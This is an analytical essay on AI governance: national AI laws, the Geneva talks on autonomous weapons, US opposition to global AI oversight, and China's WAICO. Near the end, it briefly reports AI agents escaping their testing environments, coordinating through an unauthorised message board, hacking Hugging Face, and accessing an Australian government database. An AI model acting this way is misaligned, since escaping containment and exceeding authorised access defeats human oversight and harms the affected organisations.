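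The bill died in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and Parliament's session ended. Competition helps explain why the next government didn't simply revive it, though it didn't cause the bill's death. In June 2025, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised to avoid "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and to focus on the economic benefits. He also observed that the United States and China had little interest in accepting constraints.

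Japan's government considered a stricter law before choosing a mild one. In early 2024, a team in the governing party drafted binding duties for frontier developers, with penalties. The law that Parliament passed in May 2025 mainly promotes AI research and use. It creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and lets officials investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it contains no fines. The government justified the law by saying that Japan lagged behind other countries in developing and using AI, while many of its people were anxious about the risks. It also argued that existing laws, including criminal law, already covered many harms. Those laws do cover fraud and defamation committed with AI, but they generally apply only after the damage is done.

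### South Korea: a law with its fines on hold

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen divides the law into transparency duties, safety requirements for frontier models, and wider duties for systems in sensitive areas. The safety requirements apply to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so they cover very few developers.

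Fines are also small. The maximum for failing to label AI-generated content is 30 million won, or about $20,400, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. The imaginary San Francisco company earns that much in just over a minute. The US International Trade Administration reports that the government will generally defer investigations and fines for at least the first year.

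South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers, so competition clearly influenced the law. But start-ups also complained about vague wording, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). A year of advice before any fines is a fair response to that complaint. CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures*, citing The Korea Herald, quotes an official who defended the law as a foundation "to keep the discussion going".

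IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* is more critical, citing ministry documents that describe the grace period's intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The criticism will be stronger if the government extends the period after companies have had time to learn the rules. But a temporary moratorium is still different from having no law, because South Korea can start enforcing its rules without another vote in parliament.

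### How much of the retreat did competition cause?

The EU would probably have delayed its high-risk AI rules even without foreign rivals, because the standards and authorities weren't ready. Competition made the delay easier to agree on, and it better explains the permanent relief for smaller companies. Trade threats explain less. If the EU had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would have weakened its rules for general-purpose models, which apply to the largest American developers. Instead it kept them and gave the Commission's AI Office more power to supervise systems built on those models.

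Delaying the high-risk rules will also do little to help Europe catch up in building the most capable AI models, because makers of hiring software and medical devices are not competing with OpenAI to build them. The delay may help those smaller companies survive, which is a legitimate but separate aim.

Britain is the clearest case of a government retreating because of competition, since its ministers openly link the decision to American models and the rivalry between the United States and China. Canada's bill failed because of domestic politics, and the government then gave competition as a reason for changing course. In Japan, the wish to catch up shaped the law from the start. South Korea's government had the same ambition and also wanted to help companies that didn't yet understand their duties.

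### The duties that survived

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are the most important surviving duties for AI safety. The imaginary San Francisco company would have to follow them when it released its model in March 2027, and the Commission could fine it if it broke them.

The EU's transparency rules survived too. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot unless it is obvious, and since 2 December even older systems have had to mark their output as AI-generated in a form computers can read. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for failing to mark output at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

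In South Korea, the company would have to assess and reduce its model's risks, but might still be in the grace period. Britain, Canada and Japan have no AI law that would let them fine the company for releasing a model that gives real help with a biological weapon.

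## How does the pursuit of military advantage limit AI rules?

The EU's surviving duties would apply to the San Francisco company's public release, but not to a model it built only for an army. Most other AI rules leave out defence too. Governments are less willing to limit weapons than commercial products, because a rival that ignored the limits might win a war.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state arms in response, the first takes this as proof of hostility, and both end up in more danger even though neither wanted to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when rivals can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

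Suppose State A builds an AI system that searches its own power grid and military networks for security flaws and repairs them. State A could use the same system to find flaws in State B's networks by giving it a new instruction. Satellites can count warships and missile silos, but a data centre looks the same from above whether its computers are protecting A, preparing to attack B or answering customers' questions.

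B thinks there is a 40% chance that A will show restraint. If A puts anti-aircraft guns around its cities, and restrained states are twice as likely as aggressive ones to do this, B's estimate should rise to 57%. If A instead builds the AI system, which both kinds of state would want equally, B's estimate should stay at 40%. In the stag hunt, B needed the chance of A's restraint to be at least 50% before holding back, so it would hold back after seeing the guns but race after seeing the AI system. A could invite B's inspectors to examine the system, but they might also learn where A's networks are weak.

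Armed drones create a similar problem, since a swarm that can defend a border against tanks can also attack across it. According to Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, Pakistan's defence minister told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state used autonomous weapons against another. He was speaking for one side, and the claim depends on what counts as autonomous, but it shows that rivals already see these weapons as a threat.

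### Why civilian rules leave out defence

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024. Under its terms, "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention". Countries that join it also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities comply with international law.

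The legal basis for both exemptions predates the AI race. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excludes defence. The exemptions are therefore weak evidence that competition blocked a plan for military rules. But the governments that agreed to them have adopted no binding rules for the uses they exempted.

The gap matters because armies and civilians often use the same models. If the San Francisco company sold one model to both banks and armies, it would have to meet the EU's requirements for the civilian product, but an army could use the model to choose targets without following the AI Act. Safety tests for the public release might show whether the model helps with biological weapons, but probably not whether it mistakes a school for a barracks.

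Armies already use commercial AI models for targeting. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. People could still have checked each target carefully at that rate if the military had paid for enough staff. With fifty analysts on duty around the clock, each target could have had 72 minutes of one analyst's time.

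Dual use also gives defence ministries a reason to oppose civilian rules. A law that delays a model's release, or makes its developer remove hacking capabilities, may also give the army a later or weaker model. Where no law limits military use, a company's contract with the military may be the main outside restriction. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed how much a company can lose by insisting on such restrictions.

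### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The main attempt to set rules for military AI has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or needlessly cruel. Its 128 members began discussing autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, in 2014. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

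By 2023, many governments wanted to move from discussing autonomous weapons to making law on them. That February, Latin American and Caribbean states called for a treaty in the Belén Communiqué, while the United States proposed a non-binding political declaration instead (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Later that year, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked an expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let both sides keep working without deciding whether the result would be binding. By September 2025, 42 countries thought the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

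The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. The revised report also omits references to explainability and traceability. It still says that complying with international law requires human judgement and control, but it is much less clear about what that control involves.

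### The arguments for and against a treaty

Every government in the talks accepts that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons. That law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. The governments disagree about whether it is enough.

The states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that the people who wrote humanitarian law did not have machines' targeting decisions in mind. Suppose a drone that classifies 98% of combatants and 98% of civilians correctly searches a town with 20 combatants and 980 civilians. On average, it will correctly mark about 20 combatants as targets and wrongly mark about 20 civilians, so half of its targets will be civilians. Humanitarian law clearly protects them, but it doesn't say whether a person has to check each target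 first, and a treaty could. UN human rights chief Volker Türk wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as systems whose effects humans can't adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

The United States prefers guidelines and wants each state to apply existing law. This position has some merit because existing law already forbids using the drone in the example, whatever technology it contains, while a detailed treaty might ban a machine that would make fewer mistakes than a tired soldier. The American government argued in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that reliable AI would reduce accidental harm by giving commanders a clearer picture of the battlefield. Human approval can also be impractical when a ship has seconds to stop a missile. Missile defence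 could be exempted for this reason, but attacks on people should still have specific rules.

This position predates President Trump's second term. In a 2020 statement to the expert group, *Agenda item 5(a)*, the United States already stressed that existing law applied to these weapons. However, a senior diplomat said in September 2026 that Washington's stance had hardened over the previous six months (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). India and Turkey also support relying on existing law.

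Russia goes further in resisting new commitments. It argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. It also uses procedure to slow the talks, and blocked the agenda on the first day of November's conference.

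China has taken a position between the two camps. It said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" systems, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their use, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what humans expect. Few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't switch off, so such a narrow ban would restrict China's army very little.

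### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a binding protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). France, Germany and Italy were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain did not join them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A Peruvian diplomat then proposed a slower timetable, with a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026) also reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October, which he takes as evidence of broad support for controls.

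The CCW conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Most members backed the 2028 timetable early in the week, but the text became weaker as the deadline approached. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night. Supporters gave up "protocol" for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 am on Saturday 21 November, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

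The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. The group's members will not decide whether the instrument binds them until they have finished drafting it. Løvold, whose employer, Lex International, wants a treaty, regards the result as a defeat. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" because the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

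The United States and Russia have agreed to help write a text, though they could have refused. But a government that wouldn't accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 is unlikely to accept a binding ban in 2028 unless something changes its mind. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026) quotes a diplomat at the talks who told AFP that a protocol "remains a possibility".

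Supporters could try to get around the veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of members, at least 65, can call a negotiating conference. The group counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, so about two-thirds of them would have to be CCW members and agree to a conference. However, the same article requires states to adopt new protocols the way they adopted the original treaty, by consensus, so a single state could still block the result. A treaty outside the CCW would avoid the veto, but the states with the most advanced weapons could refuse to join.

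### Even non-binding principles lose support

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits covered all military AI, including intelligence analysis and logistics, and produced only voluntary principles.

| Summit | Countries endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
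| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | Declined | Declined |

The 2026 text affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged testing, training and clear chains of command. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine endorsed it. Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

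The pursuit of military advantage explains resistance to binding limits better than it explains refusal to sign this text, because a state can endorse voluntary principles and still compete. Some delegates attributed the refusal to tension between Washington and its European allies. Governments may also fear that voluntary principles will later become the basis of law, as the states that want a treaty hope.

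Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons and plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. A single command could make safety standards more consistent, but by the time the Geneva experts finish drafting, it could have budgets, contractors and battle plans that depend on the weapons a treaty might restrict.

The Pentagon is also revising its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trump ordered the update in June, and the new version had not appeared by late September. The directive binds the American military, but a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress or any other country.

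### What past weapons bans can teach

States have sometimes banned weapons that their armies wanted. In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol against lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. The United States had been developing laser weapons that could blind, and a Chinese company was marketing one. All five permanent members of the Security Council later joined the ban.

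Like blinding lasers when they were banned, autonomous weapons are not yet widespread. But armies gave up much less by accepting the laser ban. They could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, and they had plenty of other ways to stop a soldier. Autonomy can make almost any weapon more useful, especially when an enemy jams the radio link to its operator.

Landmines are harder to ban because they are cheap and guard ground without soldiers. When members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to agree on a ban in 1996, Canada and others negotiated a 1997 treaty outside the convention. More than 160 states have joined it, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Even so, the United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades, which suggests that a ban can influence states that reject it. Austria has cited the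 similar treaty on cluster munitions as a precedent for making new law on autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

As the threat of war grew, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which was not bound by the treaty and had used mines heavily in Ukraine. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way if the major military powers did not join.

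The closest precedent for a rule that a person must approve every target may be a 1930s rule on submarine warfare. The main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before making sure its passengers and crew were safe. But a submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its main advantage, and both sides abandoned the rule during the Second World War. A human-approval rule would face the same pressure wherever waiting for approval meant losing a fight. It would have a better chance if it covered attacks on people and exempted defence against missiles, because most attacks on people leave more time to decide.

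Violations of a rule requiring human approval for drone strikes would be harder to detect than violations in any of these other cases. Mines leave injured civilians and objects in the ground, and a sunken ship leaves survivors or a missing crew. But the difference between a drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which its owner can change overnight. After a strike, outsiders can't tell from the wreckage whether anyone approved it. Records of how the system chose its target would be some of the best evidence, but the United States and Russia had the references to traceability removed in September.

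## Why does the United States reject global AI governance?

American diplomats weakened the Geneva text on autonomous weapons in line with a wider policy. The US government also opposes giving any international body authority over civilian AI, though it led the UN's work on the subject as recently as March 2024.

### From sponsor to opponent

That month, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had proposed. The Biden White House said the negotiations took nearly four months and more than 120 countries co-sponsored the text. The resolution set out non-binding principles on managing AI's risks, protecting human rights and helping developing countries use the technology. In December 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken warned the Security Council that AI could make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial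 Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*.

Both parties have supported international cooperation on AI. Trump's first administration endorsed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Trump distrusted international bodies then too, so distrust alone can't explain the change. AI was worth much less in 2019, and there was no close contest with China over frontier models.

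Vice President JD Vance announced the new approach at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, as Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR. The United States then refused to sign the summit's non-binding statement. But Vance mainly criticized national and European law. He objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*. CSIS notes that American officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance.

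Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejects "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He also listed "so-called existential risk", the danger that AI could destroy humanity, among the "ideological fixations" that he said hold back progress. In New Delhi five months later, he urged other governments to stay out of global AI governance too, and described international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

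Trump took the same position at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He added that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely, according to *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Kratsios had previously rejected central control, and he now treated discussion itself as a possible step towards it.

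The heads of two leading American developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, disagreed with him at the same meeting and warned that self-regulation was not enough (Swartz, 2026, *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*). But Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has called such fears overblown (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

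### Would a global body slow adoption?

Kratsios argues that international bureaucracy would keep people from using AI. In New Delhi, he compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks was "abandoned and left unrealized" for decades because of fear. He also believes rules focused on speculative dangers protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

The nuclear comparison barely supports his case against a global body. The International Atomic Energy Agency has promoted nuclear power since 1957, and countries built most of their reactors after its creation. High costs, national politics and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did far more than the agency to slow construction. If AI followed the same pattern, a serious accident would threaten adoption more than an international agency would.

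Kratsios himself said that a lack of public trust and uncertainty about regulation slow AI adoption in the United States. He said developing countries also lack money and technical skill. No UN body causes any of these problems, and credible international safety tests might increase public trust.

The argument is much stronger against a body that could withhold permission. Suppose the imaginary San Francisco company needed an international licence for each new model and the decision took six months. A body with 193 member governments might well take that long. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, the company's customers would be using models about 7 points behind those they could have had without the delay. The risk of such delays is a reason to deny an international body licensing powers, but not a reason to refuse to discuss safety with other governments.

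### Censorship and capture by rivals

American officials also fear that authoritarian governments would use a global body for their own ends. According to The American Bazaar, Vance said in Paris that some of these regimes had used AI to strengthen surveillance and spread propaganda. The AI Action Plan says that Chinese companies have tried to influence international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) explains that the White House doesn't want adversaries such as China and Russia to help write rules that American companies would have to follow.

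This fear is reasonable. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted a cybercrime convention that Russia had first proposed, and human rights groups warned that governments could use the powers it grants against critics abroad. A global AI body with a vague duty to prevent "harmful content" would carry the same danger. But the United States and its allies stayed in the cybercrime talks and secured some human rights safeguards, which they could not have done from outside.

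An agency that could only test whether models help people build biological weapons would have little opportunity to censor political speech. Its members could later try to expand its powers, but a treaty could give each member a veto over that. The fear of capture is therefore a better reason to insist on narrow powers and a veto than to reject an agency altogether.

The Action Plan calls for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. CSIS points out that Kratsios has instead tried to reduce the role of those bodies. That approach works only if other countries also lose interest in them.

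### Should AI rules be local?

In New Delhi, Kratsios said AI governance "must be local" because different peoples have different needs. At the Security Council in September 2026, he argued that Americans' representatives would make laws for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people, according to Anadolu Agency's Turkish-language report *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

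He is right about many uses of AI. India and Norway have different hospitals, languages and labour laws, so they may want different rules for medical or hiring software. Voters can also remove a national government that regulates badly, but have almost no control over an international agency.

However, the administration doesn't apply the principle consistently. Trump complains that 50 sets of state rules are too many, yet a company selling AI to every UN member could face 193 sets of national ones. The administration can coherently reply that sovereignty entitles each nation to a single policy of its own but doesn't require one for the whole world. If it does, it gives up the argument that differing rules are too expensive for companies.

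American officials also object when foreign governments write strict local rules. In April 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, warned in Brussels that EU regulation was driving American companies away, according to Nextgov. New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* reports that he has promised to resist the "extraterritorial reach" of burdensome regulations. His objection is fair when a European rule changes what an American company sells in Ohio. But when the EU sets conditions for selling AI in Europe, it is doing what Kratsios recommends.

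### What the leader stands to lose

The United States leads in AI, and Vance told the Paris summit that the administration "plans to keep it that way", according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. A limit that applies equally to everyone can still set the leader back more than its rivals.

Suppose the best American model scores 174 on the Epoch index, the best Chinese model scores 167, and both countries gain 14 points a year. If a treaty forbids any model above 181, the Americans reach the limit in six months and must stop. The Chinese reach it six months later, and the American lead is gone. If the treaty instead makes every developer wait 30 days before releasing a model, customers in both countries get new models a month later and the gap stays at 7 points. Requirements to test models or report accidents needn't change the gap either, provided both sides comply.

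The country leading in AI therefore has good reason to fear a cap on capability, but much less to fear testing requirements that apply equally to everyone. American officials rarely make this distinction. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that because the administration treats technological leadership as essential to national security, it can dismiss any slowing of American AI as strategically dangerous.

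In September 2026, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Roytburg noted that neither the United States nor China supported the call. The two leading countries' wish to keep their freedom of action probably explains this better than hostility to the UN, which can't explain both refusals because China says it wants the UN to play a central role.

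A lead can also be a reason to negotiate early. Other countries want American chips and models, so the United States can ask for a lot in return for accepting limits. If China catches up, that bargaining power will shrink. This argument is unconvincing to someone who thinks the dangers are small, because they would see any limit as a sacrifice with little benefit. Trump has called the existential threat from AI a "hoax", so he has little reason to give up any of that lead.

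### Exports and Pax Silica instead of global rules

The administration wants other countries to buy American AI, and its American AI Exports Program promotes packages that include chips, data centres, models and applications. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States.

In New Delhi, Kratsios announced help for countries that can't easily afford or run these systems. The US International Development Finance Corporation, the Export-Import Bank and other agencies have started programmes to help finance AI. The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, will send people with technical skills to help put AI into public services. Another initiative is meant to connect foreign companies with American technology, so that a country doesn't have to choose between importing AI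 and developing its own.

This addresses two barriers to adoption, a lack of money and a lack of skill, and it can also spread American rules. CSIS notes that Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports is meant to get other countries to adopt American "technologies, standards, and governance models". The method resembles the Brussels effect, except that companies carry the standards abroad in their products instead of changing their products to satisfy a foreign law. Buyers would have some choice of system but no vote on the standards built into it.

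Kratsios promised buyers independence: "They build it; it's yours." That is true of a data centre, but less so of a closed model that an American company controls. Four months after his speech, US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and foreign customers lost access overnight. A government could avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but the best such models are currently Chinese.

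The main coalition behind this policy is Pax Silica, which the State Department announced in December 2025. Its members want reliable supplies of what AI depends on, including minerals, energy and chips, and the United States hopes to use the group to compete with China over these supply chains, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. The coalition now includes 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's count in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

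At the group's second summit, in Washington on 25 June 2026, Helberg presented the Declaration on AI Opportunity. Its signatories commit to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). He urged governments to pursue "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to new breakthroughs, instead of trying to control every layer of their own technology. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told the summit that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

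Bean reports that 35 economies signed the declaration, which makes it hard to accept Gold's (2026) description of the White House as "lonely" in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, at least on economic policy. But signing requires very little of a government. Critics call Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and Canada and Mexico are not members. The EU is a member and still has the AI Act, so membership evidently doesn't prevent strict regulation. Bean nevertheless considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

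### Accidents abroad and empty seats at the UN

Pax Silica may protect a country's supply of chips, but it can't require an American developer to prevent accidents abroad. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. On 23 September, while Kratsios was defending national control at the UN, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation describes both cases.

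Australia can make such an intrusion illegal, but it can't send inspectors to California to check how OpenAI contains its agents. If every country made rules only for its own territory, Australia would depend on American rules it had no say in. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that losing control of AI is a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

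This is the strongest reply to the argument for local rules, although it doesn't prove that the world needs a central regulator. The United States could agree to warn Australia quickly when an American system enters Australian networks. Extending such warnings to every country would be harder, because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, and the two would need 383 bilateral agreements to cover each other and every other UN member. One treaty could do the same job without creating an agency that licenses models.

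Staying away from international talks also lets others write the standards. The United States missed the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, although Microsoft and Meta took part. CSIS thinks China is ready to fill the gap, but also that the dialogue matters less without the country that leads in AI. Both effects are plausible. A UN text that Washington ignores could still matter, because a country that imports AI might copy its definitions into its laws or public service contracts. American companies would then have to follow rules that their government had not tried to improve.

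Supporters of the UN's work say Washington is objecting to a power the UN bodies don't have. The scientific panel assesses evidence and the dialogue gives governments a place to talk, and neither can regulate anyone. UN envoy Amandeep Gill said the two were "not top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay with sovereign jurisdictions, as *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* (2025) reported.

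He is right about the bodies that exist, but Kratsios's worry about drift has some basis. At the 2025 Council meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks", and Panama's foreign minister said the world urgently needed an international regulatory framework. Even so, the United States can refuse to join a treaty and veto a Security Council decision. It can't stop other countries from using UN texts in their own laws, whether or not it takes part.

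### Rejecting authority without rejecting all cooperation

The administration opposes global governance but does not refuse to work with other countries. On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios's first speech to the Council, Trump proposed using AI to help verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons. "Hopefully the UN can play a constructive role," he said, according to dwkcommentaries' *President Trump Addresses the United Nations*. A month later, the United States called UN control of AI "counterproductive" but said it was ready to engage with other countries.

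In June 2026, Helberg said the government was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies", but he saw potential benefits in coordinating against cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not yet decided how to coordinate. By early October, it had reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

American officials oppose bodies that could overrule a national government. But they also reject some non-binding international statements on how governments should approach AI, including the Paris statement, while promoting another, the Declaration on AI Opportunity. The administration's position therefore depends on whether it likes the policy, as well as on who would have authority.

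An agreement to report dangerous AI incidents would be compatible with the stated American position, because each government would still make its own rules. But an agency that could forbid an American company to train a model would conflict with that position, even if the agency's powers were otherwise narrow.

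## What does China want from global AI governance?

China has spent three years proposing the kind of international cooperation on AI that the United States now rejects. In July 2026, it launched an organisation in Shanghai to promote that cooperation. It has also had binding AI rules at home for longer than the EU. But none of its proposals would limit which AI systems Chinese developers may train or let foreign inspectors examine them.

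### Three years of proposals

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme. The text says AI should always remain under human control and that governments should test AI systems according to their risk. It also opposes "technological monopolies" and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, a clear reference to American limits on chip exports. It supports talks within the UN on setting up an international institution to govern AI.

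China's next proposals were mostly about development, although human control and testing could have become the basis for strict international rules. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The conference where he spoke released an action plan the same day. The plan, reproduced in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI "an international public good". Most of its thirteen points concern data centres, data, skills and industrial uses. The point on safety calls for countries to build systems for testing risks and to share information about threats, but it doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to withhold it. CSIS noted that China's plan appeared three days after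 Trump's AI Action Plan and made the UN the main forum for AI governance.

China's most recent proposal, the Xiong'an vision of October 2026, is named after a new city about 100 kilometres southwest of Beijing. The city hosted a Global Governance Forum that month, and the agenda included AI, climate change and trade, according to Xinhua's *China's "city of the future" takes center stage at global governance talks* (2026). Visions, initiatives and action plans have no legal force, and of the four proposals, only Li's organisation has produced a treaty.

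### What the new organisation can do

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya, but India's World found no Western or strongly Western-aligned country among the founders. Another eight countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

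The agreement enters into force only after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it first, on 6 November, Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would keep working to get the organisation running, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in Chinese in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. At that point, WAICO had a seat in Shanghai and many signatories but did not yet legally exist.

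According to the law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), who went through the agreement article by article, WAICO deals only with civilian AI. It is meant to match countries that need AI with those that supply it, help members build their skills, encourage open-source development and bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together. His list of its functions contains no inspections, licences or penalties. Neither the imaginary San Francisco company nor a Chinese rival with an equally dangerous model would have any obligations to WAICO.

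A Council of all the members will decide by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, so China has no veto once consensus fails. Two-thirds of the members must attend. If all 38 ratify, that means 26 members, and 18 votes are enough to carry a decision if all 26 vote. With only three members, two could meet, and both would have to agree if both voted. Magliveras warns that one vote could then be enough, but that is true only if the other member abstains.

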